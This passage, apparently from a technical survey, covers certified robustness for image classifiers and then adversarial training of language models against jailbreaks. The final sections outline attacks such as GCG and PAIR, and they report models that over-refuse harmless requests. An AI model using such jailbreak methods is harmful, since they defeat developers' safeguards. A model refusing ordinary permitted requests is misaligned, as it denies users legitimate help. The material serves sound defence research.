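The minimum for x between −1 and 1 is −0.15 − |λ − 0.25|. The best slope, 0.25, gives −0.15, which is the same bound as the relaxed mixed-integer program gives before any split and is better than the −0.4 from IBP. A slope of 0 gives −0.4 and a slope of 1 gives −0.9, so a badly chosen linear bound can be worse than the interval bound.

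Semidefinite relaxations are tighter. They start from the quadratic equation a(a − z) = 0, which a ReLU's output a and input z satisfy, and weaken it just enough to make the problem convex. According to a review by appliedAI, standard solvers take time proportional to the sixth power of the number of units. A method from 2020 reduced the computation enough to handle networks with about 20,000 units and 2 million parameters.

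### Training on the worst-case bound

Bounds are often useless on networks that weren't trained to be verifiable. appliedAI describes an early semidefinite method that certified fewer than 10% of inputs on adversarially trained networks, even at a very small ε. Certified training addresses this by including the bound in the training loss.

Let mᵢ be the correct class's logit minus that of class i. The usual classification loss is

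log(1 + Σ e^−mᵢ),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. It rises as any margin mᵢ falls, so replacing every margin with its lower bound gives a number at least as large as the true worst-case loss. An attack gives a number that is at most as large:

loss on an adversarial example ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified loss.

Suppose f(x) is the margin between two classes. If PGD starts at x = 0.8, the gradient is zero and it stays there, with a margin of 0.6 and a loss of 0.44. The true worst margin is 0.1, with a loss of 0.64. IBP gives a lower bound of −0.4 on the margin, so the certified loss is 0.91. Adversarial training would minimise the loss at the point PGD found, while certified training would minimise the certified loss, either by raising the margin or by tightening the bound.

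The certified loss is hard to minimise at the start of training because the intervals in an untrained network grow quickly from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues raised ε gradually over hundreds of epochs while shifting weight from the clean loss to the certified loss. Later researchers shortened this schedule by finding better ways to initialise the network, and many dropped the gradual shift between losses. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that the best results for IBP depended on that shift.

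### Why looser bounds often train better

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that training with IBP, the loosest relaxation, often makes networks more certifiable than training with CROWN and other tighter methods. On a network that has already been trained, however, tighter relaxations certify more images. To explain why they do worse in training, some researchers had guessed that tight relaxations constrain the network too much, and others that they make the loss hard to minimise.

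Later evidence favours the second explanation. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes findings that tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous, less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights, all of which hinder gradient descent.

CROWN commonly uses a slope of 1 when u is larger than |l|, and 0 otherwise. In the example network, u and |l| are both 1 for ReLU(x). Changing the unit to ReLU(x − 0.01) makes the slope 0 and the lower bound on the output −0.40. Changing it to ReLU(x + 0.01) makes the slope 1 and the bound −0.89. The true minimum is 0.1 in both cases, and IBP gives −0.4 in both. A tiny training step can therefore cause a large change in the CROWN loss that doesn't reflect a change in robustness.

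So the problem is optimisation, and tight bounds may still be useful for training. The 2024 paper smooths the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which makes training with tight relaxations more practical. An older compromise, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the last step, and gradually shifts towards pure IBP during training.

### Mixing adversarial and certified losses

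Pure IBP training has the opposite fault from adversarial training, because it minimises a loss that can be far above the true worst case. Recent methods combine the two. MTL-IBP minimises

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × certified loss.

In the example, α = 0.5 gives 0.68, which is much closer to the true worst-case loss of 0.64 than either 0.44 or 0.91 is. SABR uses an attack to find a bad point within the budget, then computes interval bounds over a small box around it. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

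None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound, so a low training loss does not prove that a network is robust. A complete verifier provides the proof after training, using branch and bound, and may take ten minutes or more on an image.

The best balance depends on the budget ε. In the experiments in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), MTL-IBP used α = 0.004 at ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255. De Palma's own method, CC-Dist, adds a teacher network that has the same architecture and is already adversarially trained. CC-Dist trains the student to keep the activations before its last layer close to the teacher's, while a mixed loss keeps the student verifiable.

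Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, replaces the adversarial loss with the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities on the clean image and the student's on the altered one. The student can match a teacher that gives the correct class a probability of 80%, whereas ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin.

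Melis and colleagues trained networks with AD-CERT and CC-Dist, using the same teacher for both. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.2% of CIFAR-10 images and CC-Dist certified 59.8%. De Palma had reported 64.6% for CC-Dist with a different teacher, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Another approach builds the guarantee into the architecture. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. With ℓ2 distances and logits z, this means

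‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.

Suppose the correct class y leads every other class by at least M. If the perturbation changes the logits by d, the lead over class i changes by d_y − dᵢ. This is at most √2 times the length of d, and so at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. The label cannot change as long as

‖δ‖₂ < M/(√2·L).

With L = 1, a margin of 0.4 certifies a radius of 0.28, or about 72/255. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes only one run of the network and a subtraction.

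Keeping L small is difficult. Szegedy and colleagues bounded it for AlexNet by multiplying the layers' constants, but this bound is so loose that a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009. More accurate methods treat the layers together with a large semidefinite program. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) splits this program into smaller constraints on each layer to save computation. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) estimates the constant only in a small region around each input, where it can be lower than for the whole network.

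Many designers instead fix each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. An orthogonal weight matrix does this because it preserves ℓ2 distances, and a ReLU never increases them. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network of this type, BRONet-L, with 81.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy was 70.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255.

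These figures are weak evidence of robustness at the usual ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255 can move an image about four times as far as the largest of those radii, and it reduced BRONet-L's accuracy to 21.0%. SortNet, a 2022 architecture that sorts its units' values, instead limits the Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ distances. Each logit can then change by at most ε, so a prediction is certified if its margin exceeds 2ε.

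A constant of 1 also limits what a network can learn. The BRONet paper concludes that such networks lack the capacity for large margins. One response is to build bigger networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach to billions of parameters and reports the best results on nearly every ℓ2 benchmark tested. The exception was CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, where a 2022 network with 136 million parameters did better, certifying 49.0% of the images, though its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

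### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives clean accuracy and the accuracy certified against ℓ∞ perturbations. All the networks except SortNet use ReLUs. The IBP and MTL-IBP figures come from a 2025 benchmark whose developers retuned the older methods. MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy in that benchmark at both budgets.

| Training method | Clean, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
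|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (2018, retuned 2025) | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SortNet (2022) | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| MTL-IBP (retuned 2025) | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist (De Palma, 2026) | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues, 2026) | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

At 2/255, certified accuracy has risen by nine points since IBP, and clean accuracy by more than eleven. At 8/255, the newest ReLU network is only 0.56 points ahead of IBP in certified accuracy. This gap is too small to establish an improvement, since CC-Dist's average of 35.05% over six runs has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus half a point. SortNet is still almost five points ahead of all the ReLU networks.

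Kaulen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by tuning four methods across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255 the methods performed about equally well, and IBP and CROWN-IBP were best when clean accuracy mattered more. They also found that researchers commonly tune settings on the test images. Results were always worse when Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, so published figures are probably somewhat too high.

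### The gap from adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, about twice the certified accuracy of AD-CERT. Part of the difference comes from measuring one network with attacks and the other with proofs. Melis and colleagues compared their students with adversarially trained teachers of the same architecture, which helps separate the effect of the measurement method from other causes.

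| Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, ε = 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| AD-CERT student, ε = 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher, ε = 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| AD-CERT student, ε = 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The teachers' zeros come from only ten images each, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. De Palma checked 500 images for similar teachers, with a limit of 600 seconds, and certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255. These teachers may well be robust on many more images, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time.

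For the student at 8/255, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by less than one point, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy only slightly. Making the network verifiable had a larger effect, lowering robust accuracy by 5.3 points and clean accuracy by 19.9 points compared with the teacher. A likely reason is that the interval formula adds up the absolute values of the weights, so it penalises units even when their effects would cancel, as they do in f. Training would then remove useful combinations of features along with harmful ones.

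The remaining difference, from the teacher's 41.99% to the record of 73.71%, comes mostly from network size and training data, rather than from certification. The teacher is a seven-layer network trained only on the standard CIFAR-10 photographs, while the record-holder is larger and was trained with generated images.

Generated images help certified networks too. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of Lipschitz-bounded networks, reports gains of up to eight points in certified accuracy. It also cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points.

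Certified accuracy is even lower on harder datasets. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist reached 28.17% clean accuracy and 13.96% certified accuracy, at a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

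## Randomized smoothing: guarantees from predictions under noise

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier using only its outputs, so it works for networks of any size or design. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the image can alter the result. In 2019 it was the only certified defence that worked on full-resolution ImageNet photographs.

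The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They start with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and define a smoothed classifier

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + ξ) = c ).

Here ξ is Gaussian noise, which changes every intensity independently by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class for every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

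R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) ≈ −2.33, so R ≈ 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. An attacker could turn one intensity from 0 to 1 without changing the label, because the ℓ2 distance of that change is 1, which is less than R.

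### Why the label cannot change

Suppose there are two classes, A and B. The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points centred on x, and those of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. We know only that f returns A on 99% of the first cloud. To find a guarantee, we need the smallest share of the second cloud on which f could return A.

The worst possible f gives label B to the 1% of points that gain most in probability when the cloud moves. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that these are the points where the ratio of the second cloud's density to the first is highest. For two Gaussians of equal width, this ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

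Only the position along δ now matters, and in that direction the noise has standard deviation σ. If 99% of the cloud lies on the A side, the boundary is 2.33σ from x. Moving the cloud towards it leaves A with a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

With σ = 0.5, A keeps at least 63% of the votes under a perturbation of length 1. At length 1.16 the worst case is a tie, and at length 1.5 A's share could fall to 25%.

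This also explains how such heavy noise can protect against a small perturbation. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a total length of about 194, far more than the perturbation's 1.16. But the noise is spread over 150,528 directions, and only the part along the direction of the attacker's change affects the guarantee.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a shorter proof that connects smoothing with Lipschitz-limited networks. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a class's smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. An attacker who moves the image by r can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ each, so these two values cannot meet before r = R.

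The radius R is tight, meaning that no formula can certify a larger one from p_A and p_B alone. For every perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same probabilities at x, but its smoothed version predicts a different class at x + δ. For a two-class linear base classifier, R equals the distance from x to the decision boundary.

For a particular network, though, the true radius may be much larger than R. In a version of an example by Cohen and colleagues, the input is a single number, σ = 1, and f returns B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. With noise added, x = 0 lands in the B interval 46% of the time, and any other point lands there less often. So g returns A for every input, but the formula certifies a radius of only 0.1 at x = 0.

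Two earlier proofs gave smaller radii. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) introduced PixelDP. Differential privacy adds noise to answers about a database so that changing one person's record barely changes the likely answers. PixelDP applies the same mathematics to changes in an image. It adds a noise layer to the network, averages the scores over many runs, and bounds how far a small perturbation can move the averages. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, its bound gives a radius of 0.28. Li and colleagues raised this to about 0.95 in 2018 using Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Position* (2025), a position paper on certified defences, rates the worst-case analysis that gives 1.16 above both.

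### Prediction and certification by sampling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from random samples. To predict a label, their algorithm classifies n noisy copies and compares the counts of the two most common labels. It returns the more common one if a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven with probability at most α, and otherwise abstains. With n = 100 and α = 0.001, it returns a label when the vote is 67 to 33 but abstains at 66 to 34. The chance that it returns a label other than g(x) is at most α.

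Certification needs more samples:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate, A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive label A.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, which is a number that exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is 1/2 or less, abstain. Otherwise return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound).

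Step 2 uses new copies because the label that wins one sample tends to be overrepresented in it. Step 4 assumes the worst case, that all the remaining probability belongs to a single runner-up. This weakens the guarantee only slightly because most of the remaining votes usually go to one class.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive label A, the confidence bound lowers R by less than 2%. If 990 out of 1,000 do, the share is the same, but the bound lowers R from 1.16 to 0.99 at σ = 0.5. The radius is limited even when all n copies agree. The bound is then α^(1/n), which for n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 is 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 4σ would require about 218,000 copies that all agree, and 5σ would require about 24 million.

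Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test set of 10,000 images would produce at most ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues found that correcting for these possible errors made almost no difference to certified accuracy on ImageNet. *LipNeXt*, which proposes a deterministic alternative, describes even this error rate as unacceptable where security is critical.

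The guarantee also covers g, not the sampled version that people can run. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius might bring the vote close to a tie. The prediction algorithm would then usually abstain, so the attacker could stop the system from answering, though not make it give a wrong label. One remedy is to certify a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear majority. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the winner keeps at least 75% of the votes up to a radius of 0.83.

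### The original results

The table shows certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii for Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet. They tested the classifiers on 500 images and counted abstentions as errors.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
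| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the limit of 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. PixelDP had certified 16% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, with 33% clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, smoothing certified 61% of images at a radius of 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 22% at 1.0. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a network that Wong and colleagues trained in 2018 using a convex relaxation. Smoothing the same small architecture certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and smoothing a 110-layer network certified more at every radius. Cohen and colleagues attribute smoothing's advantage to the relaxation's heavy regularisation, which sets many of a network's filters to zero.

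The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the network can recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore added the same Gaussian noise to the training images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports how much training with noise helps when the noise is of other kinds. At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 (ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels), three earlier smoothing methods certified 10–13% of CIFAR-10 images with ordinarily trained networks, which is close to guessing. With noise in training, they certified 56–70%.

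### Adversarial training for the smoothed classifier

Noise in training teaches the base classifier to handle random changes, but the votes at the worst point near each image also matter. Salman and colleagues therefore applied adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Let F_y(x) be the probability that the network gives the correct class y. Their attack, SmoothAdv, uses PGD to look for the perturbation δ within an ℓ2 budget that maximises

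−log( average over ξ of F_y(x + δ + ξ) ).

Earlier attacks on smoothed classifiers had averaged the logarithms instead. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another. Lowering 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the average loss by 2.3 but lowers the average probability only from 0.455 to 0.450. An attack on the average loss can therefore waste steps on copies that the network already misclassifies.

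For each training image, Salman and colleagues drew between one and eight noise samples and used them to estimate the attack's gradient, which is an average over noisy copies of the image. They then trained the base classifier on the altered image with the same noise added. The certification algorithm didn't change. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. Pre-training on ImageNet raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy at 0.5 to 62%.

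These networks are more robust than Cohen and colleagues' networks, not just easier to certify. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on their robust accuracy, was higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' networks under attack, which is an upper bound on theirs. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier produced noticeably worse certificates, because it trains the network on altered images without added noise.

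### Removing the noise first

Both approaches require training a classifier specially for noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. The method can also certify an online image-recognition service whose internals are secret. But the denoisers were not good enough, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was only 33%.

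Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to recover pictures from noisy versions. A diffusion model multiplies the image by √α_t before adding noise of variance 1 − α_t, where the step t controls the amount of noise. To match smoothing noise of size σ, they chose the step with

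(1 − α_t)/α_t = σ²,

multiplied the noisy image by √α_t, and asked the model for a single estimate of the clean picture. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needed further training.

The table compares ImageNet results. The clean accuracy listed for each method comes from its model for radius 0.5, and models for larger radii usually have lower clean accuracy. DRT is a 2021 method for training groups of networks together.

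| Method | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in training (Cohen and colleagues) | 67% | 49% | 19% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv (Salman and colleagues) | 65% | 56% | 28% | 20% |
| Custom denoiser (*Denoised Smoothing*) | 60% | 33% | – | – |
| DRT (2021) | 52% | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 83% | 71% | 30% | 13% |

The diffusion denoiser's advantage disappears at large radii. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise is heavy, the model adds details that belong to another class. Running all the denoising steps produced sharper images but made this problem worse, because each step adds fresh noise that destroys more of the original image. A deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, avoided the problem. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 36% to 54%, but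 it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

Better classifiers trained on more data account for only part of the gain. Carlini and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a diffusion model and a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10. After they briefly retrained the classifier on denoised images, its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 63.8%, slightly higher than SmoothAdv's with extra data. Training on many noise levels also makes diffusion models better denoisers. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labeled 72.3% of images denoised by a standard diffusion model, compared with 60.1% of images denoised by a model trained only at that noise level.

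Their best CIFAR-10 system certified 65.5% of images at a radius of 0.5. The best Lipschitz-limited network certified 49.0% at a smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). Smoothing is therefore clearly ahead for ℓ2 perturbations of this size, though its system is far larger, used extra training data and gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

More recent work mostly refines this approach. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean images the classifier was trained on. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) returns to differential privacy. It treats guided denoising as a long sequence of private steps, each of which can depend on the results of earlier steps, and adds up the effect an attacker could have on each step. It reports better clean and certified accuracy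 on ImageNet under one guiding strategy.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to let the noise level σ vary between images. A low σ suits images near a decision boundary and a high σ suits those far from one, but σ can't simply depend on the image, because the proof compares the same noise at x and x + δ.

### Cost and accuracy

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Certification is slower with a diffusion denoiser. Carlini and colleagues classified 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second, so drawing 100,000 samples for one image takes about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set at one noise level takes about two weeks on one GPU.

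Prediction without a certificate takes less computation. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, each prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples per image. Accuracy was 65%, and the algorithm abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 samples, accuracy rose to 69% and abstentions fell to 1%, but each prediction took 15 seconds. Most of the abstentions at 100 samples were on images that g would have misclassified.

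*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how the noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network. It reports certification almost ten times faster, with higher certified accuracy on both datasets. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a valid lower bound on p_A, so the validity of the certificates depends on how the method controls the approximation error. The paper describes the certificates as statistically sound.

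The loss of clean accuracy may be harder to avoid. Better denoisers have reduced it, but the classifier in Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet system still drops from 88.6% accuracy on its own to 82.8% with smoothing and denoising at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several theoretical results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed classifiers.

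### Why ℓ∞ guarantees are weak

An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε on an image with d intensities can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, d = 150,528 and √d ≈ 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 then protects against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.0013, about a third of the 1/255 step between adjacent intensities in an 8-bit image. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would need an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, well above the limit of 3.8 on the certified radius for σ = 1 and 100,000 samples.

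CIFAR-10 images are small enough for the conversion to be useful at low budgets. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, at which Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images in 2019, with 86.2% clean accuracy. AD-CERT certified fewer, 65.1%, but its guarantee is deterministic. At 8/255, the required radius is 1.74, and Salman and colleagues certified about 25% of images, compared with 35.8% for AD-CERT and 40.4% for SortNet.

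Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give natural guarantees for other norms. This worked for ℓ1, but several proofs from 2020 show that ℓ∞ is different. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers any noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each intensity. Suppose the base classifier's label depends only on whether the sum of all the intensities exceeds a threshold. Raising each of the d intensities by ε moves the sum by εd, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An ε of a few times σ/√d is therefore enough to change the label.

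With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 on a 224 × 224 colour image, Kumar and colleagues' theorem limits the certified ℓ∞ radius to 2.3/255 for all such noise. Gaussian noise certifies 0.76/255, so no other noise of this kind could certify a radius much more than three times as large.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to noise that need not be independent. To certify a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible base classifier, the variance of the noise in almost every pixel intensity must grow in proportion to d. The paper concludes that in large enough images the noise will drown out the content.

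That conclusion depends on what the extra pixels contain. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples d, so the noise's standard deviation must double from σ to 2σ to certify the same ℓ∞ radius. But Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels brings the standard deviation back to σ. A classifier that does this is as accurate on the larger image with noise 2σ as it was on the smaller one with σ. Higher resolution therefore need not shrink the ℓ∞ radius if the classifier can do without the finer detail, but it does not enlarge the radius either.

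All these limits apply to certificates that use only how often each label appears under noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) states this condition explicitly in its version of the result. A method that also used information about the network's internals might do better, but it would lose smoothing's ability to work with any classifier.

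## Adversarial training and certificates for language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel's intensity by as little as 1/255, but can only insert, delete or replace whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker can choose from about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens to add to a prompt, and can't move from one to another by small gradient steps. A small edit can also change the correct response, as when adding "not" to "delete the files" reverses the instruction.

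Language models also fail in different ways. A model may give a harmful answer that its developer trained it to refuse, which is called a jailbreak, or instructions hidden in a document may hijack its response. Researchers again report the attack success rate, here the share of attacks that produce such a response. Another model usually decides which responses count. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that with the keyword-matching judges of earlier work, response length alone could change the success rate by up to 30%.

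### Training on found prompts

Mazeika and colleagues applied adversarial training directly to text in a method called R2D2. They trained against GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. One search took 20 minutes on a GPU, so running eight new searches for each of 500 training steps would have taken over 1,300 GPU hours. Instead, they kept a pool of 180 attacked prompts. Before each step, they slightly improved the attacks in eight of these prompts against the current model, and they regularly replaced part of the pool. The whole run took 128 GPU hours.

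Each training step makes the harmful response less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, and includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with R2D2, and GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had conventional safety training. R2D2 helped less against attacks that do not resemble GCG, including PAIR, which rewords the request in ordinary language. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and Mistral's own chat version scored 6.5.

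### Perturbing token embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained models on embeddings altered this way.

Let x be the embeddings of a harmful request, y a refusal, ŷ a harmful response, and f(y | x) the probability that the model gives response y. The attack looks for the change δ, within an ℓ2 budget for each token, that makes ŷ most likely. Training then minimises

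average of [ log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y | x + δ) ] − average of log f(v | u),

where u is an ordinary request and v is a good response to it. Unlike in the min-max objective for images, the attacker aims for one particular bad output. Without the last term, a model could do well by refusing everything. The term log f(ŷ | x + δ) can also fall without limit and dominate training, so Xhonneux and colleagues almost stopped rewarding further reductions below a cutoff. They called this method CAT.

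A variant, CAPO, uses no ordinary conversations. It trains the model to increase the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful response's probability by a fixed factor compared with the original model. With the usual setting, this factor is about 7.4, and CAPO penalises going further.

Ten PGD steps take 20 forward and backward passes per example, whereas R2D2's five search steps take 2,570, because GCG tries hundreds of candidate strings at each step. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 training takes 299 times as much computation as all of CAPO training. They assume that R2D2 ran for 2,000 steps with 32 attacked prompts per step. With the 500 steps and eight prompts per step that Mazeika and colleagues describe, the ratio would be closer to 20.

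The table shows results for two models. Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr-7B with CAT | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% | 5% | 10% |
| R2D2 | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |
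| Phi-3-Mini | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Two of the figures are doubtful. A share of 99% is impossible with 40 requests, and the paper's text gives 40% instead of 60% for PAIR against R2D2. Still, R2D2 clearly refused far too much, because it had learned to refuse requests worded like the harmful ones in its training data, including "Tell me a story". MMLU did not reveal this because researchers usually run it without the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat. With that formatting, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions. Zephyr-7B with CAT refused 217, so embedding training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

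CAT and CAPO never train models on appended strings, so the models' resistance to GCG is a form of generalisation. This resistance comes from the attacks used in training. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, with the CAPO loss but no perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. Training with a single attack step per example lowered it by 62.5 points. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value implies that they compared only four models.

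*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation based on a linear transformer, a simplified model in which training with a larger embedding budget lowers an upper bound on the error that altered prompts can cause. Real language models are not linear, so this only suggests why the method works. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some token-level attacks, which use real prompts, to embedding training with a similar running time.

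### Perturbing hidden activations

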